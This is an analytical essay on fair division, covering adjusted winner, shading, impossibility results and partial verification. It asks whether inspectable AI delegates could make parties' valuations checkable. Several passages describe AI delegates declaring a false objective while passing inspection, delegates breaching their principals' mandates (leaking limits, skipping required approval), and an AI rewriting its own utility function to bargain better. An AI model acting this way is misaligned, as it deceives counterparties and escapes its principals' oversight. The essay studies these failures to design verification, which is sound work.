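# Verifiable preferences and transparent AI delegates in fair division

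## Why parties misstate what they want when dividing resources

Fair division is the study of how to split something among parties who value its parts differently. Hugo Steinhaus, a Polish mathematician, founded the modern theory in the 1940s with his students Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster. Researchers still call the subject cake-cutting, where the cake stands for a single object with differing parts. The usual applications are land, inheritances, divorces and border disputes.

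A newer and far more speculative application is the division of resources beyond Earth. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, considers two great powers that each have an even chance of winning control of nearly all future resources. The powers, the United States and China in the essay's example, agree beforehand to share. Suppose each cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds. It would then value a coin-flip between 10,000 units and 1 unit no more than a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would guarantee it 5,000. AI systems might judge whether the parties had kept to the deal, or enforce it even against the party that built them.

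Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) starts from a society of a million people who each decide what to do with a distant galaxy. They will never visit these galaxies, so most of their benefit from the decision is moral or ideological. One owner may want a galaxy full of pleasure and another a galaxy full of freedom. If AI systems bargained on the owners' behalf, they would be representing rival value systems in dividing regions of space that each owner values differently.

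Parties dividing resources can benefit from wanting different things. If one wants bright, short-lived stars and another wants dim ones that burn for a trillion years, each can get well over half of what it wanted. But this kind of division requires knowing what each party wants. Each party is usually the only source of that information, and it also has the most to gain from misstating it.

### Fair shares and honest reports

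A party's *valuation* is how much it values each part of the resource, as a share of the value it puts on the whole. A convenient way to express this is for each party to spread 100 points over the parts. Because the total is fixed, a party can't get more by exaggerating how much it wants everything. If it claims to want one part more, it must claim to want another less, so it can only lie by misstating the proportions. *Shading* is reporting a valuation that differs from the true one in order to get a better share.

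Let v_i(S) be the fraction of the whole's value that party i assigns to a portion S, and let A_i be the portion that party i receives. A division among n parties is *proportional* if every party values its own portion at 1/n of the whole or more (v_i(A_i) ≥ 1/n). It is *envy-free* if no party prefers another's portion to its own (v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every pair of parties). When the parties divide the entire resource, an envy-free division is always proportional, because the largest of n shares that add up to 1 cannot be smaller than 1/n. With two parties, the converse also holds. With three, a division can be proportional without being envy-free, since a party may value its own portion at a third of the whole and another's at half. A division is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, if no other division would make some party better off without making another worse off.

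A *truthful mechanism* is a division rule under which no party can gain by misreporting its valuation, whatever the others report. Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, explain that a rule counts as proportional or envy-free by the valuations that the parties report, whereas truthfulness concerns what they get by their true ones. A rule can therefore meet every fairness criterion on the reported valuations and still leave people with bad shares if those reports are false.

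Parties can misrepresent their preferences even under the familiar rule in which one cuts and the other chooses, though neither reports a number. Mossel and Tamuz (2018), in *Truthful Fair Division*, describe a cutter who knows the chooser's tastes and makes one piece worth far more than half to herself but just under half to the chooser, who then takes the other piece. The chooser can also mislead the cutter about her own tastes beforehand.

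### Two regions, two parties

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised a rule called *adjusted winner* for dividing any number of divisible goods between two parties. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) lists proposals to use it for divorces, border conflicts and water disputes, and New York University has patented it. Each party spreads 100 points over the goods, and each good goes to whoever gave it more points. The party with the higher announced total then hands over goods until the totals are equal, starting with the good on which the ratio of its own points to the other party's is smallest. At most one good ends up split. If both parties report honestly, the result is envy-free and efficient, and both get the same number of their own points.

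Suppose party A values region X at 70 points and region Y at 30, while party B values them at 50 each. *Adjusted Winner*, a New York University website about the rule, uses the same valuations for a couple arguing over two items, and A's lie also comes from there. The regions, B's lie, and the combination of the two lies are invented.

Suppose first that both are honest. X goes to A and Y goes to B. This gives A 70 points and B 50, so A has to give B part of X. If A keeps a fraction p of X, their totals are equal when 70p = 50 + 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6 and each party gets 58.3 of its own points.

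Now suppose A learns B's valuation and reports 51/49. A still outbids B for X, but its lead in total reported points shrinks to 51 against 50, so it gives up only 1/101 of X. A now holds 69.3 points by its true valuation, and B holds 50.5 by its own.

B can also gain by misreporting when A is honest. If B reports 69/31, A wins X, but B still wins Y by one point. B then appears far behind, with 31 announced points to A's 70, so the adjustment gives it about 28 percent of X. B ends up with 64.0 of its true points, and A with 50.4.

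If both try it at once, A's 51 on X loses to B's 69, and B's 31 on Y loses to A's 49, so each region goes to the wrong party. After the adjustment, each side has 57.5 points by the announced valuations, which looks nearly as good as the honest result, but only 41.7 by its true valuations. Each party ends up with exactly the share the other would have received if both had been honest.

| Reports on X/Y | What A receives | A's true points | B's true points |
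|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest (A 70/30, B 50/50) | 5/6 of X | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Only A shades (A 51/49, B 50/50) | 100/101 of X | 69.3 | 50.5 |
| Only B shades (A 70/30, B 69/31) | about 72% of X | 50.4 | 64.0 |
| Both shade (A 51/49, B 69/31) | all of Y and 1/6 of X | 41.7 | 41.7 |

*Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, by Pacuit, Parikh and Salame, helps explain why shading works. It proves that each party gets exactly 50 announced points when the two reports are identical, and more as the reports move apart. When one party shades its report to within a point of the other's, both announced totals fall towards 50. The honest party's announced points are its real points, so it gets barely more than half. Nearly all of the surplus that comes from the parties' different tastes goes to the shader, whose real points differ from the ones it announced.

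Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each party gains by shading only if the other is honest. If B is honest, A gets 69.3 by shading and 58.3 by being honest, but if B shades, A gets only 41.7 by shading and 50.4 by being honest. B's figures follow the same pattern. This makes behaviour harder to predict than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party would do better by lying whatever the other did. Aziz and colleagues found much the same pattern in the general case. When the parties may report fractions of a point, the rule need not have an exact equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither party would want to change alone. It always has approximate equilibria in which one party tells the truth and the other submits a near-copy of that party's valuation, but the rule does not determine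 which party takes which role.

When only one party in the example lies about its preferences, the outcome is still envy-free and efficient by the true valuations, since neither party falls below 50 points and no trade could help both. The lie only shifts points from the honest party to the liar. When both lie, the outcome is very inefficient, because each party gets 41.7 points but would get 58.3 if they swapped shares.

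An honest party keeps at least half of the whole by its own valuation, whatever the other party reports, so Pacuit and colleagues call honesty the only safe policy, though not always the best one. The *Adjusted Winner* site goes further and dismisses manipulation as a practical problem, arguing that a liar would need precise information about the other side's points. This argument has some merit. If B's true valuation is 52/48 and A, believing it is 50/50, reports 51/49, then X goes to B and A gets 32.0 points instead of the 57.4 it would have received by being honest.

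But A can lie more cautiously and still gain. If it reports 60/40, it gets 63.6 points against a B at 50/50 and 62.5 against a B at 52/48. Both results beat honesty, and the report leaves a wide margin for error. The site itself concedes that divorcing couples can often guess each other's points well. Rival powers that have studied each other for decades might manage it too, and a chatbot can do the arithmetic. So ignorance of the other side's preferences seems a weak safeguard when galaxies are at stake.

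### No deterministic rule removes the temptation

A division rule is truthful if no party can gain by misreporting what it wants. Bu and colleagues proved that no deterministic cake-cutting rule, meaning one that always produces the same division from the same reports, is both truthful and proportional. Yiling Chen, John Lai, David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia had posed the question about a decade earlier. The result holds even when there are only two parties, both place some value on every part of the cake, and the rule may throw parts of it away. Bu and colleagues also ruled out truthful deterministic rules that guarantee each party about 97.4 percent of a proportional share, but they left open whether one could guarantee some much smaller fraction.

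The theorem does not quite apply to the example with X and Y. If everyone agrees beforehand on a list of regions, each uniform throughout, the parties can ignore the reports and split every region equally. This rule is truthful because reports do not affect the division, and it is also envy-free. However, it would give A and B 50 points each instead of 58.3, so preventing lies this way loses the entire gain from their having different tastes.

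The impossibility applies when parties also report the boundaries where value changes. A party could then lie about the boundaries as well as about the points. It seems more realistic to assume that parties report boundaries when dividing space, because a volume that is uniform in starlight may be very patchy in heavy elements, and which of these matters depends on what a party wants to build there.

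Some division rules reduce or remove the incentive to misstate preferences. Rules that are both truthful and envy-free exist for some restricted valuations, such as those that only rise along the cake, and *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) explores weaker forms of truthfulness for risk-averse parties. Randomized rules like those Mossel and Tamuz constructed can make honesty the best policy on average, provided that the parties trust the randomization.

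### What the parties could do if valuations were known

All of this trouble comes from private information. If every party's valuation were known, nobody would need a rule that rewards honesty, and the parties could look for a good division directly. Dietrich Weller proved in *Fair division of a measurable space* (1985) that an envy-free and efficient division always exists.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, avoid the problem of honesty by assuming the parties' valuations are known. They study the rule that picks the division with the highest product of the parties' values. It is envy-free and efficient, and no party ends up with less value when there is more to divide, which would matter to parties gaining access to more resources. Cut-and-choose lacks this last property. In their example, Alice and Bob divide a riverbank, and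 then new land appears at its eastern end. Alice moves her cut in response, and the value of Bob's best piece drops from 7.53 to 6.11.

Even if their valuations were known, A and B could still disagree about how to divide the resources. A division is envy-free and efficient whenever A gets between 5/7 of X and all of it, and B gets the rest. As A's share of X increases across this range, A's total rises from 50 to 70 points and B's falls from 64.3 to 50. Adjusted winner picks the point where both have 58.3. The product rule gives A all of X, for 70 points against 50, because 70 × 50 is slightly more than 58.3 × 58.3. A will prefer the product rule and B will prefer adjusted winner. The two outcomes in which only one party shades are close to opposite ends of the range, so shading was in effect a covert way of arguing over which fair division to choose.

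Extra demands can also be impossible to meet, however much the parties know. *Fair Division with Market Values* (2024) describes a case with three parties where no envy-free and efficient division gives everyone a piece of equal length. A demand for equal volumes of space could have the same problem.

These problems are still much better to have, which is why verification is attractive. If AI delegates with inspectable objectives did the bargaining, the parties could check each other's valuations and apply a rule such as the product rule to them, instead of looking for a truthful mechanism, which cannot exist. But both parties must be able to check. A party that reveals its valuation and cannot see the other's is in the same position as B when only A shaded, where B got 50.5 points and could not prove that A had lied.

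## What would have to be checked

Suppose each party sends an AI system, its *delegate*, to bargain for it. The party, which may be a person, group or value system, is the delegate's *principal*. A delegate's *objective* is the valuation it acts on, which may differ from its principal's. If B can inspect A's delegate and read its objective, B no longer has to take A's word for how much A wants region X.

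In a related mailing list post, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that merging might suit two AIs much better than two companies. Companies that trade miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to keep managers working in the owners' interest. For two AIs, merging would mean something like creating a third AI together.

### The argument in four premises

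The case for using inspectable delegates in fair division goes like this:

1. Misreporting pays because nobody can check the reports.
2. Other parties can inspect an AI delegate.
3. What they find when they inspect it is the principal's valuation.
4. Once everyone knows the valuations, the parties can apply a fair rule to them directly.

If all four premises hold, the parties no longer need a truthful mechanism.

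The first and last premises have good formal support. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players with private information, which can include what they value. Let U(t, s) be the payoff that a player with true valuation t expects when the others treat it as having valuation s. If nobody can verify anything, an outcome is stable only if U(t, t) ≥ U(t, s) for every false s, a condition economists call incentive compatibility. This is weaker than truthfulness, because honesty only has to be best on average, given what the player believes about the others. Even so, in some classic bargaining problems no efficient outcome satisfies it.

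DiGiovanni and Clifton then let players disclose their private information verifiably, meaning that a player can stay silent but can't disclose anything false. The condition is then no longer needed, because although a player at 70/30 might still gain if the others took it for 51/49, it has no way to make them do so. Players can also choose to reveal their information only to those who have committed to the same arrangement, so that A could not learn B's valuation while hiding its own.

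They need conditional disclosure because inspection can reveal too much. In their example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also see where the army is weak. Inspecting a delegate might similarly reveal the worst deal its principal would accept. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much a principal can lose from such a leak. A simple rule-based negotiator captured 70 percent of the available surplus on average, but none after Liu added a sentence to its messages stating its principal's limit. Liu scripted the other side to exploit the limit fully, so it was harsher than most current AI negotiators.

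The second premise depends on future technology. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the abilities they assume as out of reach for current systems. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* says only that sufficiently advanced AIs might be able to verify each other's decision algorithms. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* expresses more doubt, because AIs produced by training rather than deliberate design could be as opaque to each other as human brains are. It adds that later systems might rebuild themselves to be more transparent if that won them better deals.

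But I think most of the trouble lies in the third premise.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, the player that discloses its valuation also receives the payoff. With a delegate, the delegate discloses the valuation and the principal receives the payoff. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the principal and the delegate separate preferences over the same outcomes. For example, a self-driving car might favour the motorway while its passenger prefers the beachfront. The paper scores how well their preferences match, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.

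Their score depends on a distance measure that they don't specify. If we use root-mean-square distance and weight equally every division that gives A some fraction of X and some fraction of Y, a 51/49 delegate and its 70/30 principal score 0.82. So a delegate can resemble its principal fairly closely and still win the principal the 11 extra points that A gained by shading.

### Four things to verify

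The phrase "verifiable preferences" covers four different checks:

- **Execution:** the delegate will act as its declared objective says.
- **Objective:** the declared objective is the one it really has.
- **Fidelity:** that objective matches the principal's own valuation.
- **Provenance:** nobody altered the principal's valuation for the sake of the division.

A delegate can fail to follow its instructions without any deceit. Liu gave 17 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) written mandates for negotiations over things like refunds and rent. Each mandate set a limit, a range of deals the model could accept alone, and a range where it had to ask the principal first. About 48 percent of the agreements the models reached broke at least one duty to the principal, such as keeping the limit secret or getting approval when required. Liu ran the models with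 little or no extended reasoning and tested none of the leading proprietary systems, so the best current delegates may do better, but a declared objective is still weak evidence of what a delegate will do.

A delegate can also pass the execution check and fail the objective check. It might want 70/30, declare 51/49, and bargain exactly as a 51/49 delegate would. *The Confidence Game* (2026) shows how a test can miss this. The researchers had an AI agent state the payoffs it expected from each of two signals, then scored whether it sent the better signal according to those numbers. They point out that this tests the arithmetic linking the numbers to the choice, but not whether the numbers are right.

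*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition of fidelity under which a delegate represents someone well if the decision procedure leads to outcomes of the same expected value as when that person takes part. The delegate doesn't have to copy everything its principal would say, since much of that has no effect on the decision. Fidelity therefore depends on the division rule. If the rule splits every region equally whatever anyone reports, any delegate is a perfect representative. Under adjusted winner, a difference of a few points in what a delegate reports can decide who gets X.

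Jarrett and colleagues compare the delegate with how the person would behave. If A would have shaded their stated preferences, a delegate that shades them in the same way represents A perfectly by this measure. Fair division needs the delegate to match what A wants, which is harder to test because A's behaviour is no longer a reliable guide to those wants.

Provenance concerns events before the inspection, which may leave no trace in the delegate. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* raises a similar problem: even if others could search an agent's entire internal structure, making sure it hadn't secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand would take a lot of effort.

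### Four parties that look honest

Each of the following parties sends a delegate that an inspector could read from end to end.

| Case | Execution | Objective | Fidelity | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open delegate at 51/49, principal at 70/30 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Honest delegate, principal with a secret veto | Passes for the delegate, fails for the party | Passes | Passes | Passes |
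| Principal really changed to 51/49 last week | Passes | Passes | Passes | Depends on why it changed |
| Principal has never settled what it wants | Passes | Passes | No answer | No answer |

In the first case, A values the regions at 70/30 but builds a delegate that actually values them at 51/49. The delegate declares 51/49 and bargains accordingly. Against an honest B, A gets 69.3 points, the same as when it lied in person, but B is now reassured by an inspection report. Records of how A built the delegate might expose this, but only if they also show what A itself wants.

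The secret veto is harder to classify. A's delegate splits its points 70/30, as A does, and agrees to the adjusted-winner division. A then rejects the deal and holds out for all of X. A can call getting all of X fair too, since the product rule picks that division, but it leaves B with 50 points instead of 58.3. The delegate did everything it said it would. B wrongly assumed that the delegate's agreement bound A, so an execution check has to cover everyone who can overturn the result.

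A veto isn't dishonest in itself. The mandates in Liu's experiment reserved some deals for the principal's approval, which protects people from bad delegates. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal also tightened its limit partway through, so an inspection at the start would have gone out of date. If B knows about a veto, it can refuse to negotiate on those terms or ask for its own veto.

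The third principal really does value the regions at 51/49 now. Perhaps it learned last week that Y contains more heavy elements than it had thought, in which case a fair rule should use the new valuation. Or perhaps it changed its preferences because 51/49 would win it nearly all of X. The delegate could be identical in both cases, so B can't tell which happened by inspecting it. A's motive is also less obvious than it looks, because its share is worth 69.3 points only by the valuation it gave up, and 50.5 by its new one.

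The fourth principal has no settled valuation, but its delegate needs one in order to bargain, so someone has to supply it. An inspector can confirm that the delegate holds this valuation and acts on it, but has no settled valuation from the principal to compare it with. Researchers who build AI models of individual people face a mild version of this problem. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a measure that divides a model's accuracy by how consistently the person answers the same questions two weeks later. A model that is right 60 percent of the time gets a perfect score if the person repeats only 60 percent of their own answers.

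### AI parties and represented parties

Dai was thinking of AIs that bargain for themselves. Such an AI is its own principal, so fidelity is trivial and the first case can't arise, but the other checks still matter. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced AI might have reason to change what it wants to bargain better. That would make provenance more of a concern than it is with humans, who can't easily rewrite their own preferences.

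An AI party may also send a delegate. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers an AI that hands its remaining preparations to a successor, and another Center on Long-Term Risk text considers AIs that deploy subagents bound to instructions others can audit. The delegate's fidelity then matters again, but if inspectors can also read the AI that sent it, they can compare the two objectives directly.

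They can't do this with a human or a group. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that already deal with other people on a user's behalf, such as Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone. Making such a delegate more transparent would not make its user any more transparent. The same would be true of the great powers and galaxy owners in Forethought's scenarios, unless they were AIs themselves.

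Current AI systems also represent individuals poorly even when nobody is trying to cheat. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its predictions with that person's answers in 19 new studies. The predictions scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. This was only slightly more than the 0.734 the same model scored with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions averaged only 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that a low average error on personality questionnaires often meant the model had guessed what people in general would say. GPT-4 did best, and it is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

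A principal could avoid some of these errors by writing its 100 points into the delegate. But the delegate would have to extrapolate for any region its principal had never considered, which would be nearly every region when dividing galaxies.

Generic guesses are especially damaging in fair division, because the gains come from the parties' differences. Suppose both delegates guess the average of A's and B's valuations, 60/40. Adjusted winner then has no basis for deciding who should get most of X. If the tie-break favours A, each party gets 58.3 true points, as if both had been honest. If it favours B, each gets 41.7, as when both lied. A coin toss would give each party 50 points on average, the same as cutting every region in half.

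## What division rules can do with evidence about preferences

An inspection can be useful without revealing a party's whole valuation. For example, it might show only that A gives region X between 60 and 80 points. Economists call this *partial verification*, meaning that some false reports are impossible or always detected, while others are not. How much it helps depends on which lies remain possible and what happens to a party caught lying.

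### Evidence that rules out some lies

The standard model comes from Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986). Each party has a *type*, here its true valuation. A party of type t can claim to be any type on a list M(t), which always includes t. The list contains every type when there is no verification, and only t when verification is perfect.

Economists who study rules without verification rely on the *revelation principle*, which says that whatever a rule can achieve when people lie, some other rule can achieve when everyone tells the truth. The second rule does this by building in the lies people would have told. If A would have reported 51/49 instead of its true 70/30, the second rule gives A the same share for reporting 70/30 that the first gave for 51/49. A then has no reason to lie, so theorists can limit their search to rules under which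 everyone reports truthfully.

Green and Laffont showed that the principle can fail when some lies are impossible. Suppose A's true valuation is 70/30, 60/40 or 50/50, and an inspector catches every lie of more than ten points but misses all others. If A is at 70/30, it can claim 60/40 undetected, but not 50/50. If A is at 60/40, it can claim 50/50 undetected. There is also a spare region that any party would want. A and B agree that A should get this region as compensation if its true valuation leaves it little to gain from trading with B, which is the case at 60/40 and 50/50.

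A rule meant to award the region to parties at 60/40 and 50/50, but not to a party at 70/30, can't accept a claim of 60/40, because a party at 70/30 would make that claim too. It has to award the region only for a claim of 50/50, which parties at 60/40 and 50/50 can make but a party at 70/30 can't. A party at 60/40 then has to lie to get the region. No rule under which parties report honestly can achieve the same result, because it would have to award the region for a report of 60/40, which a party at 70/30 can also make.

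Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* restores the principle. It requires that if one type can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first can also pass as the third:

if t₂ ∈ M(t₁) and t₃ ∈ M(t₂), then t₃ ∈ M(t₁).

The ten-point inspector violates this condition because two lies that are each too small to catch add up to one that is large enough to catch. In *Implementation with partial verification*, Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest the condition may be too restrictive. They also show that partial verification, combined with compensating payments, can allow efficient trade between two parties where it would otherwise be impossible.

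Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, argues that the principle survives if we separate what a party claims from the evidence it shows. Someone with $10 in their pocket can claim to have $20 but can't show $20. In the example, A would state its valuation, and the rule would then specify which inspection A had to pass. A party that claims 60/40 has to pass the inspection for 50/50, which a party actually at 60/40 can do but a party at 70/30 can't. Under this rule, everyone who gets the region has told the truth.

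Strausz adds that rules which can't demand particular evidence can achieve the same results if the parties can also make unverified claims and some outcome is bad for every type, so that the threat of it discourages unwanted messages. Fair division always has such an outcome, since no party wants to get nothing. The failure of the revelation principle therefore mainly affects how rules should be designed, rather than what evidence can achieve. The parties should ask for the hardest test that a deserving claimant can pass, even if it tests for some other valuation.

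### Tests that catch only large lies

An inspector will probably find it easier to tell a 70/30 valuation from 20/80 than from 68/32. Suppose parties can report any valuation within some small distance of the truth, and nothing further away. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012) proved in *Mechanism Design* that truthful rules can then achieve exactly the same outcomes as they could with no verification, however small the distance is. The result covers rules that can also pay people.

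The same is true in voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says that if there are at least three candidates and each of them can win, the only voting rule that nobody can manipulate is a dictatorship. This remains true even if voters can lie only by swapping two neighbouring candidates in their true ranking.

An inspector who catches only large lies adds nothing, because any rule that removes the temptation to tell small lies also removes the temptation to tell large ones. The case of two regions, X and Y, shows why. Suppose nobody gains from a one-point lie under some rule. Then a party at 69/31 does not prefer the share for 68/32 to its own, and a party at 68/32 does not prefer the share for 69/31. The share for 69/31 must therefore contain more of X and less of Y, if the two shares differ at all. A party at 70/30 cares even more about X, so it won't prefer the share for 68/32 to the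 share for 69/31. Since it also doesn't prefer the share for 69/31 to its own, it gains nothing by claiming to be at 68/32. The same reasoning rules out 67/33 and every larger lie.

But truthfulness is a strict standard, and this evidence helps a great deal with rules that don't meet it. Let a and b be the points that A and B report for X. As long as a is larger than b, adjusted winner gives A a fraction 100/(a + b) of X. If inspectors catch every lie of more than five points, A's best undetected lie is to report 65 instead of 70. This gets A 60.9 points, only 2.5 more than honesty would, whereas reporting 51 would have gotten it 11 more than honesty.

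If both parties shade by five points, A reports 65 and B reports 55. These still add up to 120, so the division is the same fair one that honest reports would have produced, and each party gets 58.3 points. The disastrous outcome in which each region goes to the wrong party can't happen as long as inspectors keep each lie below ten points, which is half the gap between the two true valuations. A party does lose points if it reports honestly while the other shades. If A reported 70 against B's 55, it would get 56 points.

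Parties with similar tastes would need more precise inspection, but they have less to lose. If A's true valuations were 55/45 and B's were 50/50, five-point lies could send X to the wrong party. Each would then get 47.6 points instead of 52.4.

### Reading silence

Parties might also volunteer evidence. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that people with proof will usually show it, even if nobody can force them to.

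Suppose A can either prove its true valuation, without losing any points by doing so, or stay silent. Everyone knows that A has the proof, and B's valuation of 50/50 is public. A wants to appear to care little about X, because its share of X shrinks as its points for X rise. If A's valuation is 70/30 and B treats silence as a sign that it is 100/0, staying silent gets A two-thirds of X, which is worth 46.7 points to it. Proving 70/30 gets A 58.3 points, so A prefers to provide the proof.

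B has reason to assume the worst about a silent party. Suppose B instead assumes that a silent party is at 75/25. Every party that gives X fewer than 75 points then does better by proving its valuation. Only parties above 75 have a reason to stay silent, so B should raise its estimate, which leads more of them to prove their valuations. This continues until only a party at 100/0 has nothing to gain from doing so. Economists call this process *unravelling*. B has a similar reason to prove its own valuation. If B values X and Y equally, A has proved 70/30, and A treats B's silence as 0/100, B keeps 77 percent of Y. That is worth 38.5 points to B, compared with the 58.3 it would get by proving its valuation.

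This result would be convenient for fair division, since nobody would need a right to inspect anyone, but it depends on several assumptions. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, examine the assumption that the other side can respond to small differences in what it learns. In one of their examples, a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller profits only if the buyer chooses an expensive bundle, which she does if she expects a quality of at least 3/4. A seller whose product's quality is above 1/2 can prove that and withhold the exact quality. The average quality in this range is 3/4, so the buyer chooses the bundle, even though half of these products are below 3/4.

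Full disclosure is still a stable outcome in their model, but no longer the only one. Adjusted winner can cut X at any point, so it responds to small differences. If A and B had to choose among three ready-made treaties, A might be able to withhold some information.

The argument also assumes that providing proof takes no effort or money and that B knows which way A would like to mislead it. But the most doubtful assumption is that A has a proof at all. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, point out that if a party doesn't provide a document that a test requires, nobody can tell whether the party has it.

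Suppose A is equally likely to be at 60/40 or 90/10, and has a proof only half the time. A party at 60/40 shows its proof if it has one. A party at 90/10 stays silent either way, because B can't distinguish it from a party that has no proof. A third of the silent parties are then at 60/40 and two-thirds at 90/10, so B's best estimate is 80/20. If the parties apply adjusted winner to this estimate, a party at 90/10 gets 69.2 points by staying silent and would get 64.3 by proving its valuation. A party at 60/40 without a proof gets only 46.2, less than half of the whole by its own valuation, even though it has hidden nothing.

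Parties whose preferences can't be inspected, such as human governments, would often be in this position. If such a party agreed to a rule that treats missing evidence as a sign of dishonesty, it would be penalized for being opaque, even if it had nothing to hide.

### Imperfect tests

Real tests will catch some lies and miss others. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, a party reports its type and then takes a pass-fail test that depends on the report. Each type has some probability of passing each test, and any party can fail on purpose. In an earlier, simpler model from Caragiannis and Elkind's group, each lie has a fixed chance of going undetected.

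Ball and Kattwinkel work out when one test per type is enough, so that the parties can simply ask for honest reports and check each with its own test. Let α(s|t) be the probability that a party of type t passes the test for type s. If honest parties always pass, the condition is

α(t₃|t₂) × α(t₂|t₁) ≤ α(t₃|t₁) for any three types.

For example, if a party at 70/30 passes as 60/40 with probability 0.6, and a party at 60/40 passes as 50/50 with probability 0.6, then a party at 70/30 must pass as 50/50 with probability at least 0.36. When every probability is 0 or 1, this requirement is the nested range condition. The ten-point inspector violates it, because both small lies always pass and the large one never does. A test satisfies it if the chance of passing falls exponentially with the size of the lie. So the problem that Green and Laffont found arises when a test has a sharp cut-off, but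 not when it becomes gradually stricter.

Choosing the test at random can also help. A 2023 version of Ball and Kattwinkel's paper considers a valuable prize meant for one type and a lesser prize meant for two others. The rightful winner of the valuable prize can pass either of two tests, but each of the others can pass only one. If nobody knows in advance which test they will face, a false claim succeeds at most half the time. This deters false claims if anyone who fails gets nothing and the valuable prize is worth less than twice the lesser one.

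How reliable would a test have to be to stop A from shading? Let H be what a party gets by being honest, L what it gets from a lie that succeeds, and C what it gets if it is caught. If the test catches the lie with probability q, lying doesn't pay as long as

q ≥ (L − H)/(L − C).

When B reports honestly, A gets H = 58.3 by reporting honestly and L = 69.3 by reporting 51/49. If a caught liar gets half of each region (C = 50), A is deterred once the chance of detection reaches about 57 percent. If a caught liar forfeits everything, about 16 percent is enough.

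These figures assume the test never catches an honest party by mistake. If it does with probability f, honesty is worth only (1 − f)H + fC, so the test has to catch more liars.

| Penalty for failing the test | Detection needed if honest parties never fail | If they fail 5% of the time | If they fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each region | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| Nothing at all | 16% | 20% | 33% |

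The calculation treats A as indifferent to risk and certain of B's valuation. It also covers only a party at 70/30, and the rule's designers won't know whether they are dealing with one. A party at 100/0 has more to gain from reporting 51/49, so deterring it takes 66 percent under the milder penalty and 33 percent under the harsher one, even with no mistakes. B gains less than A by shading, and about 41 percent is enough to deter B under the milder penalty.

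A can also choose a smaller lie. Under the milder penalty, and again with no mistakes, deterring a claim of 60/40 requires a detection rate of 39 percent, and deterring 69/31 requires about 6 percent. Suppose a test catches 60 percent of parties that lie by 19 points but only 20 percent of those that lie by ten. A would no longer report 51/49, but it would report 60/40 and get 60.9 points on average, which is still more than it would get by being honest. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to determine whether a test deters lying.

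### What harsh penalties do to the honest

Harsh penalties are tempting because they make poor tests sufficient. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if every lie has even a small chance of detection, large enough payments can make honesty the best policy under any rule. A party that could lose enough won't risk even a slight chance of being caught. In their model, honest parties are never caught by mistake, so large payments don't harm them.

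A party dividing regions can lose at most its share, unless it has also put up a bond, and often it can't lose even that much. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, people can walk away after failing a test, which limits the penalty. In their main application, a seller sets prices for buyers whose claims it can partly verify, and its profits therefore depend on how good the verification is. If A can walk away and take half of each region instead, no penalty can leave it with less than 50 points, and the relevant figure is 57 percent.

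Honest parties can fail the tests by mistake, which is another reason for mild penalties. If they fail 5 percent of the time and failure means forfeiting everything, an honest A's average falls from 58.3 points to 55.4. If they fail 20 percent of the time, it falls to 46.7, and A would be better off skipping the tests and splitting both regions equally. Under the milder penalty, an honest party that fails still gets 50 points.

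This affects fairness as well as averages. A rule that guarantees every honest party a proportional share must leave at least 50 points to anyone who might be honest. With a 5 percent error rate, keeping this guarantee raises the required detection rate from about 20 percent to 59 percent.

Parties that dislike risk will object even more. Suppose A cares about the order of magnitude of its share, like the great powers in Forethought's example. If honest parties fail 5 percent of the time and those that fail keep only 1 percent of each region, an honest A would prefer an equal split. A's dislike of risk would also make it easy to deter, so a much lighter penalty would be enough.

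Forfeiture also gives B a reason to tamper with the test. If A's share goes to B, B gets 100 points when A fails and 58.3 when an honest A passes. Giving the forfeited share to a third party would remove this motive, but then neither A nor B would get those resources.

Ball and Kattwinkel's tests cost nothing to run. If tests are expensive, the parties can still deter A by running them only some of the time, since A cares about its overall chance of being caught. Under the milder penalty, a perfect test would deter A if the parties ran it 57 percent of the time. An honest division gives each party 8.3 points more than an equal split would, so testing this often is worthwhile if each test costs each party less than about 14.7 points, or almost 15 percent of the value of everything they are dividing. Parties dividing galaxies are unlikely to find tests too expensive.

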